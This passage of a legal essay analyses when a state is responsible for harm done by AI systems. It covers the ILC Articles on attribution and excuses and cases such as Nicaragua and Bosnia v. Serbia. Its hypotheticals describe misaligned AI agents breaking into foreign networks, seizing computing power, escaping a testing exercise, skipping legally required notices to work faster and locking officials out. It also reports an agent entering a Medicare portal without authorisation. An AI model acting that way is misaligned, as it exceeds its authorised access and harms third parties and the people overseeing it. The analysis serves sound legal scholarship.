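The score is a weighted average of five ratings between 0 and 1: how well the state understands the system (weight 0.25), can predict it (0.25), can override it (0.30), has time to intervene (0.10) and can audit it afterwards (0.10). The threshold rises with π, the probability that the most civilian-looking target is in fact civilian. With the paper's default settings, the threshold is 0.7π + 0.28, or 0.98 for wholly civilian targets such as hospitals. Even the paper's hypothetical well-governed system, used for comparison, scores only 0.91. The exception would therefore mostly protect operations against military or mixed targets. The weights are illustrative, and no court has adopted the ratio of military advantage to harm on which the threshold is based.

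State responsibility is also separate from the guilt of individual commanders, which is much harder to establish. Malik and colleagues cite *Blaškić*, in which the appeals judges of the Yugoslavia tribunal rejected a negligence standard. A commander had to have information that put them on notice of offences, and knowing of some risk was not enough. A commander may get no such notice before an AI system working at machine speed causes harm. The statute of the International Criminal Court sets a looser "should have known" standard for military commanders.

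### A ministry's model attacks a hospital

Suppose Canada's defence ministry licenses a commercial model from an American company to protect its networks. The model detects suspicious traffic coming through a server at a public hospital in Chile. Although nobody has asked it to act outside Canada, it breaks into the hospital's network and shuts it down, and surgeons lose access to patient records for two days. Whether Chile can attribute the model's conduct to Canada depends on the company's role.

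| The vendor's role | Whose conduct Chile would rely on | Attributable to Canada? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained the model, which the ministry runs on its own machines | The ministry's | Yes, under Article 4 |
| Trained and hosts the model, while ministry staff set its tasks and permissions | The ministry's | Yes, under Article 4 |
| Operates the whole service under contract | The vendor's | Only if another rule applies, such as Article 5 or 8 |

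If the vendor only trained the model, the flaw may well be the vendor's fault, but Canada chose the product and put it into service, so Chile doesn't need to attribute the training to anyone. The same would be true of a rifle from a private manufacturer.

Hosting the model on servers in Virginia changes little, because the ministry is still using it to defend the ministry's networks. The location of the servers also doesn't make the attack an act of the United States. The case is harder if the vendor installs an update overnight and the updated model attacks the hospital an hour later. The update is the vendor's own act, but the attack is probably still attributable to Canada, because Canada was running the agent and had accepted that the agent's behaviour could change without notice.

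The position changes if the vendor's employees watch the networks, set the model's permissions and respond to its alerts, because they are not an organ of Canada. Article 5 could apply if Canadian law had given the vendor public powers. Otherwise Chile would need Article 8, where the International Law Commission's approach was more favourable to states. A state that gives lawful instructions to outsiders generally does not assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. The Commission suggested asking whether the unlawful act was really incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. But if the outsiders were under the state's effective control, ignoring a particular instruction would not prevent attribution.

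Shutting down a server that seems to be relaying an attack looks incidental to defending a network. If the model had instead taken over the hospital's computers to get more processing power for itself, Chile would find it much harder to show that the act was incidental to that defence.

Canada's position therefore depends heavily on whose staff operated the system, which gives governments a reason to outsource. Outsourcing offers only partial protection, because Chile could still rely on the ministry's own conduct. If an official approved the model's access to foreign networks, that approval is an organ's conduct under Article 4, whoever operated the system afterwards. Chile would then have to show that the approval itself breached an obligation, which is a different claim from one that Canada attacked the hospital.

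### Does it matter that nobody meant it?

Chile must prove a breach of an obligation as well as attribution. The International Law Commission stressed that Article 7 does not settle whether the conduct breached an obligation, and that a departure from instructions may be relevant to that question. Canada would argue on this point that it never intended to affect a hospital.

On EJIL: Talk!, Van Benthem raises nearly the same problem. A state uses an AI model to defend itself, and the model carries out an operation that interferes with another state's sovereignty, without the knowledge of the people who deployed it. Van Benthem asks whether the duty to respect sovereignty includes any requirement of intent. She treats this as a question about the content of that particular duty, and looks for its elements in governments' published positions on international law in cyberspace.

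*Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024) cites the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, whose experts agreed that a state's cyber operation can violate sovereignty through unintended consequences.

Haataja analyzes a defensive program called Chaos, which traces hostile cyber operations to their source and can disrupt the computers behind them. If Chaos only collects intelligence abroad, few states would currently object on sovereignty grounds. Disruption or limited physical effects would more likely violate sovereignty, and serious physical effects would probably also be an unlawful use of force. A malfunction would not change either conclusion. On this reasoning, Canada would probably be in breach over the hospital, because most states that treat sovereignty as a binding rule accept that harm to individuals or to governmental functions violates it.

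Smaller intrusions are less clearly violations of sovereignty. Haataja reads the French and Iranian positions as treating any unauthorised penetration of their systems as a violation, while New Zealand does not go that far and Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule. If a foreign government department had run the Medicare agent, Australia would have had a reasonable claim on the French view and a poor one on New Zealand's. Lack of intent would not have decided the claim on either view.

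The ban on intervention in another state's internal affairs is different because it requires coercion and therefore intent. Haataja looks for that intent in the state's reasons for using the software, so an unplanned shutdown of a Chilean hospital would not be an intervention. The choice between soldier and weapon could matter here. Suppose the model locked the hospital's records and demanded that Chile change its policy on data centres. If the model is a weapon, it has no intent that could count as Canada's. If it is more like a soldier, a court might have to decide whether its aim was also Canada's. Haataja's view of such systems as human tools supports treating the model as a weapon, which seems the safer answer until a court rules on what a model intends.

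### Mistakes in self-defence

A state may also argue that its system made an honest mistake. This argument has the most support in the law of self-defence. For example, a navy might station armed autonomous underwater vehicles off its coast, and a malfunction might cause them to mistake two lawfully passing foreign warships for an imminent attack and sink both.

Article 51 of the UN Charter preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Read strictly, it does not protect a state that was wrong about the attack, however careful it had been. There is some support for a more lenient rule. After the United States shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, it suggested that it might not be responsible for a mistake of fact, and Britain, France, Japan and several other states seemed to agree. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic has tentatively accepted a limited excuse for honest and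 objectively reasonable mistakes in on-the-spot defensive reactions. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* likewise judges a state's decision to act in self-defence by the information available at the time.

A malfunctioning vehicle has no honest belief to assess, so any excuse has to rest on how carefully people built, tested and deployed it. At a minimum, they would need to train it on enough good data, test it in realistic conditions, carry out a proper legal review, and anticipate encounters with other states' autonomous systems. A stricter proposal would require an "abundance of caution", including very high confidence in the system's performance, deliberate attempts to hack it, and trials against an adversarial AI. The state that used the system would have to prove that it had met the standard. The navy would probably fail the stricter test, since thorough testing should have exposed the fault.

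There is a case for going further and refusing the excuse altogether. The excuse is appealing when a captain has seconds to decide and may die by waiting, but a navy testing software has months and can decline to deploy it. However, states have not adopted strict liability for such errors, and reasonableness seems the more likely standard.

Canada could not easily rely on this excuse. Suspicious traffic from a hospital server falls far short of an armed attack, and Haataja doubts that programmers can fully encode the political judgments needed to recognise one.

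### Could Canada plead force majeure?

Article 23 excuses a state's conduct when an irresistible force or an unforeseen event beyond its control makes compliance materially impossible. The standard example is a storm blowing a military aircraft into foreign airspace. The test is strict. In the *Rainbow Warrior* arbitration between New Zealand and France, the tribunal required absolute and material impossibility and rejected France's plea.

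A misaligned agent's conduct is unlikely to qualify as force majeure. Canada could have complied by restricting the model to its own networks. The event must also be neither foreseen nor easily foreseeable, which is hard to argue after the incidents of 2026. The plea also fails if the state was negligent, even if the injury was accidental.

Article 23 has two further exclusions. A state cannot plead force majeure if the situation is due to its own conduct, alone or in combination with other factors, or if it has assumed the risk of that situation. The Commentary requires the assumption of risk to be unequivocal and directed towards those to whom the state owes the obligation. A treaty in which Canada promised to answer for its AI systems would meet that test, but deploying an autonomous agent in Ottawa without announcing it would probably not. The exclusion for a state's own conduct applies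 only if its contribution was substantial, and it may not cover a contribution made unwittingly and in good faith. Chile would therefore do better to argue that the event was foreseeable and within Canada's control.

Force majeure is more plausible if a third state sabotaged the model. If the saboteur corrupted the training data before the ministry tested it, Canada would have to explain why the tests missed the problem. If the attack came later and got past reasonable security, the plea is stronger. Marques would still rarely accept the plea, because data poisoning and similar techniques are well documented, and only highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation might break the causal link. Even if the plea succeeds, Article 27 leaves open whether Canada must compensate for material loss.

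## When does a private AI company exercise governmental authority?

Canada's best argument over the Chilean hospital was that a vendor's staff, not the defence ministry's, had operated the model. Article 5 limits that argument because it can attribute an outside body's conduct to the state. Maddocks, writing in the *Virginia Journal of International Law*, describes this as attribution based on an actor's performance of government functions. The claimant doesn't have to show that any official directed the company or could have stopped its software.

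### What Article 5 requires

The body cannot be a state organ, because Article 4 already covers organs. The Commission had in mind public corporations, semi-public agencies, privatised companies that kept some regulatory role and, in special cases, ordinary private companies. It matters little whether the body is public or private under national law, or whether the government owns shares in it. A wholly private AI company can therefore qualify, and majority state ownership does not guarantee that a company will.

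The state's law must also empower the body, and according to the Commentary, it must specifically authorise the conduct as an exercise of public authority. A law is not enough if it merely permits an activity as part of general regulation or lets citizens generally defend themselves. If the United States allowed any company under cyberattack to hack back, and one company's AI agent shut down a server in Brazil, Brazil could not use Article 5 to attribute the shutdown to the United States. It would have a much better case if an American statute had commissioned that particular company to attack foreign networks for the government, as kings once commissioned privateers.

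The power must be governmental. The Commission did not define this word because, beyond a certain limit, its meaning depends on a society's history and traditions. It listed four particularly important factors: the content of the powers, how the law confers them, their purposes, and how far the body is accountable to the government for using them. Its examples are fairly easy cases: private prison guards who may detain and discipline people under a court sentence or prison regulations, and an airline with delegated powers over immigration or quarantine.

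The body must also be using its public power in the particular instance. A railway company with its own police force acts for the state when its officers make an arrest, but not when it sells tickets or buys carriages. This condition will exclude most of what a large AI company does, even if part of its business has a public mandate.

### Dredging and cocoa beans

*Jan de Nul v. Egypt* (2008) shows how investment tribunals separate public power from ordinary business. Two Belgian dredging companies had contracted with the Suez Canal Authority to widen and deepen part of the canal. They accused the Authority of withholding information about the work before they bid. The Authority had public powers, such as issuing decrees on navigation and charging ships for passage. But the tribunal found that the Authority had dealt with the dredgers like any customer looking for the best price, and declined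 to attribute its conduct to Egypt.

The tribunal looked at whether the Authority had used *prérogatives de puissance publique*, powers that only public bodies have. Improving the canal was the Authority's core task, and procurement law governed the bidding, but neither fact affected the tribunal's decision.

UNCTAD's *Hamester v. Ghana* describes the other case, in which the claimant, a German company, had formed a joint venture with the Ghana Cocoa Board, a statutory company, to renovate a cocoa factory in Takoradi. The claimant complained that the Board had withheld cocoa beans. The Board had regulatory powers over the cocoa trade, but in its 2010 award the tribunal thought that any commercial partner might have acted the same way in a price dispute. It held that an act was not attributable to the state merely because it served some general public interest.

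This is in slight tension with the Commentary, which lists purpose among its four factors. The best way to reconcile them is probably to treat a public purpose as evidence that a power is governmental, but not as a substitute for having such a power. For example, an AI chatbot that explains visa rules to tourists serves a public purpose but has no authority over anyone.

The awards bind only the parties to them, and the Commentary also refers more loosely to public functions that state organs normally exercise. A claimant could argue that this wording covers a company whose AI analyses intelligence for a government, even if the company has no coercive power. *Jan de Nul* and *Hamester* would make that argument difficult.

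### Detention, benefits and visas

Detention is the clearest case for Article 5. Suppose a Danish statute allows a private company to run an immigration detention centre and to use an AI system to decide whom to hold and release. Under the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations, the authorities must tell detained foreigners without delay that they can have their consulate informed. The company has trained the system to close cases quickly, and the system stops telling detainees about this right because doing so slows it down. Forty Kenyans spend weeks in the centre before their embassy learns they are there.

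Kenya could attribute the failure to Denmark. The company has a statutory power to detain people, and it was exercising that power when it failed to send the notices. Denmark could not rely on a contract term requiring the notices, because Article 7 attributes conduct to the state even when an empowered body, like an organ, breaches its instructions. The failure would be attributable to Denmark even if the ministry, the company and its engineers had all wanted the notices sent.

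Attribution is harder to determine if the system strays from its job. If it broke into a Kenyan police database to check a detainee's identity, it would be doing delegated work by forbidden means, and Article 7 would probably still apply. If it instead took over foreign servers to get more computing power, Kenya could cite *Caire* and argue that the system had used access it had only because of its public role. If the system had used cloud accounts that also served the company's retail customers, Denmark could reply that the takeover was part of the company's private business. That reply would be much weaker if a ministry had run the system, because a ministry has no retail customers.

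Governments often share the work of deciding benefit claims with private firms. In Britain, private firms carry out health assessments for disability benefits and civil servants decide the claims. If an AI company took over the assessments on the same terms, the final decision would still be the conduct of a state organ under Article 4, even if the civil servant approved every recommendation without reading it. Article 5 matters when the company's system issues the refusal itself. The same is true of visas, although a visa refusal rarely breaches international law because states have wide discretion over whom to admit.

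A government could also let a company take such decisions without legal authority. For example, a ministry short of staff might switch off human review, leaving the vendor's system to issue refusals that no statute authorizes. Read literally, Article 5 would not apply, which would leave the ministry better off than if it had outsourced lawfully. A tribunal would probably avoid this result by relying on the ministry's own decision to switch off the review, or on Article 8 if the vendor was following instructions.

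### Licences, contracts and subsidies

AI companies depend on governments in many ways that involve no delegation of public power.

| What the state does | Example | What the company gains | Conduct attributable under Article 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegates | A statute lets a company detain migrants | Public power over other people | Yes, when it uses that power |
| Licenses | A regulator lets an AI system recommend medicines | Permission to do something otherwise forbidden | No |
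| Buys | A ministry pays for translation software | Payment | Not by virtue of the contract alone |
| Subsidises | A government helps to fund a data centre | Money | No |

A single deal can combine procurement with delegated power. A private prison operator, for example, has a procurement contract, but its power over prisoners comes from the sentence or the prison regulations. The contract mainly settles who will exercise that power and at what price. A claimant should therefore look for a legal power over third parties. The contract's value and the company's dependence on it prove very little under Article 5.

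Canada's vendor is probably providing a commercial service rather than exercising governmental authority. Companies routinely buy network defence, so a contract to protect a ministry's networks does not by itself delegate governmental authority. If Canadian law had authorised the vendor to disrupt foreign servers for the government, Chile would have a good claim against Canada.

Model testing is similar. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, pays a developer to run a hacking exercise, and the developer's agent gets onto the open internet and damages a Polish company's systems. Article 4 would apply if the Institute's own staff were running the agent. If the developer's staff were running it, the Institute would be buying a research service, and developers and universities routinely test models without public authority.

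A statute could give the developer governmental authority by letting it inspect competitors' models, demand their documents or block a release. Governments already authorise private classification societies to inspect ships and issue the safety certificates that treaties require. Even under such a statute, the agent's escape would be attributable to the United Kingdom only if the exercise was part of an inspection of a competitor's model.

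### Utah's acne pilot

In 2026 Utah agreed to let an AI system from the company Nolla Health diagnose mild acne and prescribe creams for it. This looks more like delegation than most licences do, because the state made a special arrangement with one named company. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* sets out the terms. The office and the profession's regulator sign an agreement that relaxes an existing rule for one company and one product for a limited period. The system may prescribe only certain low-risk topical treatments. At first, two independent Utah-licensed physicians must approve each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. The checks become lighter only if the system performs well.

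Two of the Commentary's factors give a claimant's case some support. The main purpose of these agreements is public, because the office wants evidence on whether the state should change its rules. Nolla is also strictly accountable to the office. It must file monthly safety summaries and report any severe adverse event within 24 hours, and the office can end the agreement at will.

But the content of the power is decisive. Private doctors prescribe acne cream without acting for Utah. The system can't compel anyone to do anything, and patients can ignore its advice. Strict reporting doesn't make the activity governmental either, since banks and airlines also report to regulators. The office says that an agreement is not an endorsement and does not license AI companies to practise a regulated profession. A state can't avoid attribution just by how it labels an activity, but here the office's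 description matches the facts.

The way the law confers the power also suggests that the company is not exercising governmental authority. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) made its agreement with another company, Doctronic, under a statute that lets the office grant limited relief from regulation. The statute gives a public power to the office, while the company receives an exemption. The office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page refers to "delegating" tasks to AI, but the tasks are prescription renewals that take up clinicians' time.

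Suppose a French tourist in Salt Lake City has a serious reaction to a cream that the system should not have prescribed. France could not attribute the prescription to the United States under Article 5. It could attribute the office's approval of the pilot under Article 4, but it would then have to show that the approval itself breached an obligation, as Chile would with the Canadian official's approval. The tourist's more realistic remedy is a malpractice claim, which the agreement leaves intact.

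### The Medicare agent

Australia's claim fails two of these conditions. Nobody has pointed to an American law that empowered OpenAI to gather foreign health data or enter foreign computers for the government. American law allowed the company to build and run AI agents, as it allows other companies to write software, but that permission did not delegate governmental authority to it.

The agent was not doing public work either. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), the intrusion came to light among OpenAI's training and evaluation activity, which is consistent with a company working on its own products. OpenAI sells its models to the American government, including the Defense Department. But even if one of those contracts delegated public power, the Medicare task would have fallen outside that power, just as the Suez Canal Authority's purchase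 of dredging services fell outside its public powers.

Australia might argue that intelligence agencies break into other countries' servers, but so do criminals, and acting like an intelligence agency does not give OpenAI the legal power it lacks. The answer would be different if an American statute had commissioned OpenAI to collect data on foreign health systems. The agent's conduct would then probably be attributable to the United States even though it chose an unauthorised route into the portal, because Article 7 covers acts that exceed the authority granted.

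### When the officials are gone

Article 9 covers people who exercise governmental authority without legal power to do so, because the responsible officials are absent or have failed to exercise it. The circumstances must also call for someone to exercise that authority. In *Yeager*, the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal applied this principle to Revolutionary Guards who had run immigration and customs checks at Tehran airport just after the 1979 revolution. The tribunal noted that the new government must have known what the Guards were doing and had not specifically objected.

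According to *The Relevance of Article 9 of the Articles on State Responsibility*, the drafting papers suggest that the Commission was thinking of people who fill an administrative void in war or natural disaster. It can be hard to decide whether an activity counts as governmental. The Lieber Institute's *Article 9 and the Attribution of Armed Groups' Attacks* treats the attacks by Hamas and Hezbollah as clearly public because they used military force against another state, but civilian services are less obvious.

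Suppose an earthquake destroys a capital and the ministries stop working for three weeks. A logistics company's AI system, which normally routes lorries, starts rationing fuel and closing roads, and people obey it. It also takes a foreign airline's fuel. Routing lorries is private business, but rationing fuel and closing roads look governmental. The official authorities are absent, and even a partial collapse would suffice under the Commentary. The Commentary also requires only that the circumstances called for some exercise of authority, not necessarily the conduct in question. A need for rationing could therefore be enough to meet that requirement, even if nobody needed the airline's fuel.

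The main obstacle is the wording of Article 9, which covers a "person or group of persons". If the company's staff saw what the system was doing and kept it running to help the city, a court could treat them as the persons exercising authority. If they had all fled, no such person would be left. Under Gaeta's approach, a court would look to whoever deployed the system, but they had deployed it to route lorries while the government was working normally, so attribution would probably fail. If a law had put the system in charge of rationing before the earthquake, Article 5 would still apply and the airline's home state would not need Article 9.

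A misaligned system might also cause the absence of official authority itself, by locking officials out of their own networks and running services in their place. It would then be difficult to argue that the circumstances called for a takeover, because the takeover created them. Some scholars also confine Article 9 to groups that act in the interests of the state's authorities or with their acquiescence. On that reading, the locked-out government would be a victim of the system, at least until it regained the power to switch the system off and chose to leave it running.

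## How much state direction or control over an AI company is enough?

Most AI companies have no public powers, so a claimant can rarely rely on Article 5. Article 8, the rule on instructions, direction or control, is more promising because it depends on what the state did, not on the company's legal status. The conduct need not be governmental, so if a ministry told a video-game studio to have its AI agent break into a foreign bank, the break-in would be the state's act.

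The leading judgments concern rebels who took money and weapons from a foreign government and then committed crimes that the government may not have ordered or wanted. A misaligned AI raises a similar problem, because it may also act in ways that no government ordered or wanted.

### American support for the contras

In *Nicaragua v. United States*, decided by the International Court of Justice in 1986, Nicaragua argued that the contras, the rebels fighting its Sandinista government, were mercenaries whom the United States had recruited, paid and commanded. On that view, every kidnapping and killing by the contras was an act of the United States.

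The Court accepted much of the factual case. The United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the FDN, a contra force. It shared intelligence on Nicaraguan troop movements and provided supply aircraft, and its advisers worked closely with the rebels on a number of operations. Edgar Chamorro, a former FDN leader, stated in an affidavit that the CIA had chosen or approved the group's political leaders. He also described a 1983 CIA directive not to destroy farms and crops, and a 1984 directive to the opposite effect.

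Under the complete dependence test, a court treats a formally private body as an organ of the state if it is merely the state's instrument. The International Court of Justice found no clear evidence that the United States had controlled the contras "in all fields". The contras went on fighting even though Congress authorised no military aid after 1 October 1984. They had depended far more on the United States in the early years, which gave it the potential to control them, but the Court lacked evidence of how far it had used that potential. A congressional committee had concluded in 1983 that the United States could control the contras only by stopping the aid.

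Under the effective control test, the claimant must instead show that the state controlled the particular operations in which the violations occurred. The Court held that the following forms of involvement were not enough, even in combination and even if the American share was decisive:

- financing the force
- organising, training, supplying and equipping it
- selecting its targets
- planning the whole of its operation
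- exercising general control over a force that depended heavily on American help

The Court reasoned that the contras could well have committed the abuses without American control. Nicaragua had pointed out that new American money preceded every offensive. The Court accepted that the contras might have had to wait for funds, but found that this did not show that the United States had planned each offensive.

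The United States was still responsible for its own conduct. The Court held that American help to the contras breached the duties not to use force and not to intervene, as the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia later noted (ICTY, 1999). The Court also attributed to the United States the acts of certain Latin American operatives who had mined ports and attacked oil installations. American agents had paid these operatives, supervised them and given them specific instructions.

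### When a company is only an instrument

The International Court of Justice (2007) returned to both tests when Bosnia sued Serbia over the massacre of Bosnian Muslims by Bosnian Serb forces at Srebrenica in July 1995. The government in Belgrade had supported those forces for years, paid the salaries of some of their officers and handled the paperwork for General Ratko Mladić's promotion. Without this support, the Bosnian Serbs could not have carried out their most significant operations.

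The Court found that the Bosnian Serbs were not completely dependent on Belgrade. Their leaders had disagreed with Belgrade over strategy, which the Court took as evidence of a limited but real margin of independence. It described complete dependence as exceptional. The test is meant to stop states from escaping responsibility by acting through bodies whose independence is fictitious.

Proving that the company depends completely on the state would help a claimant a great deal, especially if the AI was misaligned. The company would count as a state organ, and Chen and colleagues confirm that Article 7 covers such de facto organs as well as official ones. The state therefore could not defend itself by showing that the company, or its agent, had broken instructions.

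Suppose a government sets up a nominally private laboratory on an army base. The government is its only funder and customer, appoints its directors, assigns every project and can overrule any decision. If one of the laboratory's agents damaged a foreign power grid during an assigned project, the damage would probably be attributable to the state, even if everyone at the laboratory had tried to prevent it. A state has far less control over a company that raises private capital, sells to the public and can refuse government work.

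A state might still be responsible for the conduct of part of a company's workforce. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a state that assembles a team from a private cybersecurity company and government institutions to manage an emergency, and keeps full authority over what the team does. The state would be responsible for the team's conduct, but not for the company's other conduct.

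The ICTY also described how private individuals can become part of the state through their actual behaviour within its structure. One of its examples was Pieter Menten, a Dutch civilian who wore a German uniform and worked as an interpreter with a German special unit in occupied Poland. Dutch courts treated him as a functionary of the enemy. By analogy, a software engineer who works in a military cyber unit and takes orders from its commander may be acting for the state, regardless of who pays the engineer's salary.

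An AI company's dependence on a government for computing power would not be enough by itself. A government might supply all the chips a company needs and threaten to withdraw them. That resembles the American power to cut off aid to the contras, which the International Court of Justice treated as potential control in Nicaragua v. United States. The claimant would still have to show that the government had used the threat to run the company.

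### Overall control and why the Court rejected it

The ICTY had proposed a test that was easier to meet in its 1999 appeal judgment on Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes. The judges had to decide whether the war in Bosnia was international, because some of the charges depended on it. They asked whether the Bosnian Serb forces had been acting for Yugoslavia, and reasoned that the answer must be the same in criminal law and in the law of state responsibility.

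The tribunal distinguished between individuals and organised groups. If a state uses a lone individual or an unorganised crowd, a claimant must show that the state gave specific instructions for the unlawful act or publicly approved it afterwards. For an organised armed group, overall control is enough, even if the state did not order the particular crime. A state has overall control if it finances, trains, equips or otherwise supports the group, and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military activity in general.

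The reason for the distinction is that organised groups have a chain of command and rules, and their members normally obey the head of the group rather than acting alone. A state that controls the group can therefore expect to control its members. The tribunal also compared such groups to the disobedient soldiers in *Youmans*.

An AI company has a hierarchy, rules and a head, so the reasoning in *Tadić* fits it fairly well, but the tribunal confined the overall control test to military and paramilitary groups and required specific instructions for groups without a military structure. A claimant would have to persuade a court to extend the test to civilian companies. This would be worth trying, because overall control would make the state responsible for the group's activities even when they went against the state's wishes. However, the tribunal based the rule on members obeying the head of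 the group, and a misaligned agent does not reliably do so, which weakens the case for applying the rule.

In 2007 the International Court of Justice declined to follow the tribunal. It gave three reasons:

- The tribunal tried individuals for crimes and had not needed to decide a question of state responsibility.
- A test may suit the question of whether a war is international without suiting the question of whether a state is responsible for a particular act. The two questions are different, and logic does not require the same answer.
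- A state is responsible only for its own conduct, and overall control stretches the connection between a state's organs and its responsibility "almost to breaking point".

Bosnia had also argued that genocide consists of many acts spread over time and place, so the Court should consider Belgrade's control over the whole campaign. The Court replied that the attribution rules do not change with the nature of the wrong unless states have clearly agreed on a special rule. By the same reasoning, a claimant could not avoid the ordinary test by arguing that AI is too dangerous for it. Even if an AI agent caused a catastrophe, the claimant would have to prove that the state controlled the operation in which it happened.

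In his dissent, Vice-President Al-Khasawneh argued that overall control is a more appropriate test when the state and the group share the aim of committing international crimes (International Court of Justice, 2007). This argument would rarely support attributing a misaligned AI's conduct to a state, because by definition nobody shares the AI's unwanted aim.

Eatwell (2019), in *State Responsibility for the Unlawful Conduct of Armed Groups*, accepts that the effective control test lets state sponsors avoid direct responsibility by keeping their distance from their proxies, but she opposes the overall control test and proposes making states responsible for complicity instead. Perez-Leon-Acevedo (2025), in *Rethinking Attribution Standards for State Responsibility Concerning Mass Atrocities*, examines the case of Russia and the Wagner Group, a private military company, and finds that the Articles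 still apply, despite difficulties of doctrine and proof.

The strict test leaves a gap that governments can exploit. But a looser test would make it easier to bring unfounded accusations, and the risk is considerable with AI companies because many governments fund them and coordinate plans with them. If the overall control test covered companies, a government could become responsible for an AI agent it had never heard of. Other courts have sometimes used looser tests, but the Court's ruling remains the safest statement of the general law.

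### Instructions, direction and control

Effective control is only one part of Article 8. Mačák argues in *Decoding Article 8 of the International Law Commission’s Articles on State Responsibility* that instructions, direction and control are three separate standards, and that lawyers often treat them as one.

The drafting history supports reading "instructions", "direction" and "control" as alternatives. In 1974 Roberto Ago proposed attributing the conduct of people who were "in fact acting on behalf of" the state. James Crawford, who later took over the Commission's work on the subject, suggested wording in 1998 that covered people acting on the state's instructions or under its "direction and control". The drafting committee changed "and" to "or" because it did not want to require both. The Commentary also describes the three terms as alternatives, but elsewhere it treats direction and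 control as much the same thing, as Crawford did in his book.

A state gives instructions only if it decides on an operation and tells a subordinate outside the state to carry it out. A shared goal is not enough, and neither is a general call to patriotic hackers. During the Iranian revolution, Ayatollah Khomeini urged young people to expand their attacks on the United States and Israel, but the International Court of Justice held that this did not authorise the specific operation of seizing the American embassy. The state need not specify every detail, though. Mačák argues that a state which gives deliberately vague instructions takes the risk that someone will interpret them in a way that makes the state responsible.

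That point matters more for AI than for most human contractors, because people usually give an AI agent a goal and let it choose the steps. If an intelligence service told a company to get a document "by any means", it would have little basis for objecting that the company's agent had broken into a server to find it. If the service had asked the company only for help understanding the document's subject, the instruction would not show that the service meant to authorise a break-in.

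Mačák understands direction as continuing guidance within a relationship of subordination, even if the state never orders a specific act. As evidence, Mačák suggests looking for threats or inducements, an idea borrowed from a World Trade Organization ruling on subsidies. In the example of Stuxnet, separate teams reportedly wrote parts of it, probably without knowing about the larger project, and some of the work went to organisations involved in cybercrime. If the states behind Stuxnet guided and paid such teams over a long period, that could be direction. This is a plausible reading of the text, but courts have said very little about direction, so relying on it alone would be risky for a claimant.

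For control, Mačák accepts the effective control test, under which the state must take part in planning the operation, choosing targets and providing support throughout. The Court held in *Nicaragua* that planning and target selection were insufficient, so these can only be evidence of control, not proof of it. Mačák also quotes a more useful formulation by the scholar Stefan Talmon, which requires that the state be able to control how the operation begins, is carried out and ends.

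| Test | What the claimant must show | What is attributable |
|---|---|---|
| Complete dependence | The company is merely the state's instrument | Everything it does in that capacity, including unauthorised acts |
| Instructions | The state told the company to carry out the operation | The instructed conduct and whatever is incidental to it |
| Direction, as Mačák reads it | The state guided a subordinate company over time | The conduct to which the guidance related |
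| Effective control | The state controlled the particular operation | Conduct that was an integral part of the operation |
| Overall control, which the Court rejected | The state supported an organised armed group and helped to plan its general activity | The group's activities, even without specific orders |

### State-owned companies

Owning an AI company does not make a state responsible for what the company does. International law generally treats companies as separate from their owners, except where the corporate form is a mere device or a vehicle for fraud. According to the Commentary, a state does not become responsible just by founding a company, even by a special law, or by owning it and in that sense controlling it.

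The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal applied this approach after the Iranian revolution. When a state-owned oil company seized property, the tribunal did not attribute the seizure to Iran, because nobody had proved that Iran had used its ownership to direct the company to do it. The tribunal did attribute conduct to the state in other cases, where the state had used its ownership or control specifically to achieve a particular result.

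For attribution, a government with a 60% stake in an AI developer is in much the same position as any other shareholder until it uses the stake to direct or control the conduct in question. If the directors it appointed voted to have the company's AI agents collect data from foreign ministries, the vote would be strong evidence of direction or control. But a vote only to enlarge a data centre would not be evidence that the state directed or controlled a later break-in at a foreign ministry by an agent running there.

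### From the state to the company, and from the company to the AI

When an AI agent causes the harm, Article 8 requires that the state instructed, directed or controlled the company, and that the agent's act was part of the conduct the state instructed, directed or controlled. With ordinary software, a program's acts are easy to link to the company. For example, if an engineer runs a script that wipes a foreign server, wiping the server is the engineer's act.

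Misalignment can leave a company without control of its AI even if the state fully controls the company. Suppose officials approve every step the company's staff take, and the staff do exactly as they are told, but the agent does something neither group wanted. The state would argue that it cannot have more control over the agent through the company than the company itself had. It could cite the Commentary's exception for peripheral conduct that escapes the state's control. Because no official originated the agent's act, the state could also cite the 2007 judgment, in which the Court asked whether Belgrade's own organs had "originated the genocide" through instructions, direction or control.

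The claimant can reasonably reply that the state needs to control the operation, not each act within it. In *Nicaragua*, the Court referred to control of the operations "in the course of which" the violations occurred, and in 2007 it referred to effective control over the action "during which the wrong was committed". The claimant could add that conduct under a state's effective control is attributable to the state even if an instruction was ignored. A state that controls a company's hacking operation should not escape responsibility just because the company's agent chose the wrong server.

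On Gaeta's view that AI systems are tools, the "persons" under Article 8 would be the company's staff, and the agent would be the means they used. A claimant would therefore not have to treat the AI itself as a person under state control.

One limit on this reply is that the act must still belong to the operation. An agent that uses an unexpected method to reach its assigned goal is probably still carrying out the operation, but one that pursues a goal of its own, such as acquiring computing power, may only be using the operation as an opportunity. The Commentary does not distinguish means from goals, but doing so seems the most workable way to decide whether an AI's conduct was integral or peripheral to the operation.

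The other limit concerns operations that nobody can steer once they begin. Suppose officials can order a company to release a swarm of agents, but neither they nor the company can redirect or stop the swarm afterwards. On Talmon's formulation, the state controls only the beginning of the operation. A strict court could therefore find no effective control, which would reward governments for using less controllable AI.

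A court could avoid this result by assessing the state's control over the people. If officials decided when the staff would release the swarm, at what target and with what safeguards, they controlled all the human conduct in the operation. This is the better reading, since Article 8 is about the conduct of persons. Relying on instructions would also be simpler, because a state can order a release without controlling what follows. The claimant would then have to show that the harm was incidental to what the state had ordered.

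### No state involvement

In the Medicare case, nothing reported so far suggests that an American official asked for the figures on medicines, approved the run or supervised it. Australia therefore has no state instructions, direction or control to rely on. Showing how much control OpenAI had over its agent would not help Australia, because it would not connect the company to the state.

OpenAI also does not meet the complete dependence test, because it has private investors and millions of customers. Even the ICTY's looser test would require the United States to have helped plan OpenAI's activities. That test is also difficult to apply because OpenAI is not an armed group.

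### A state that funds and tests a model

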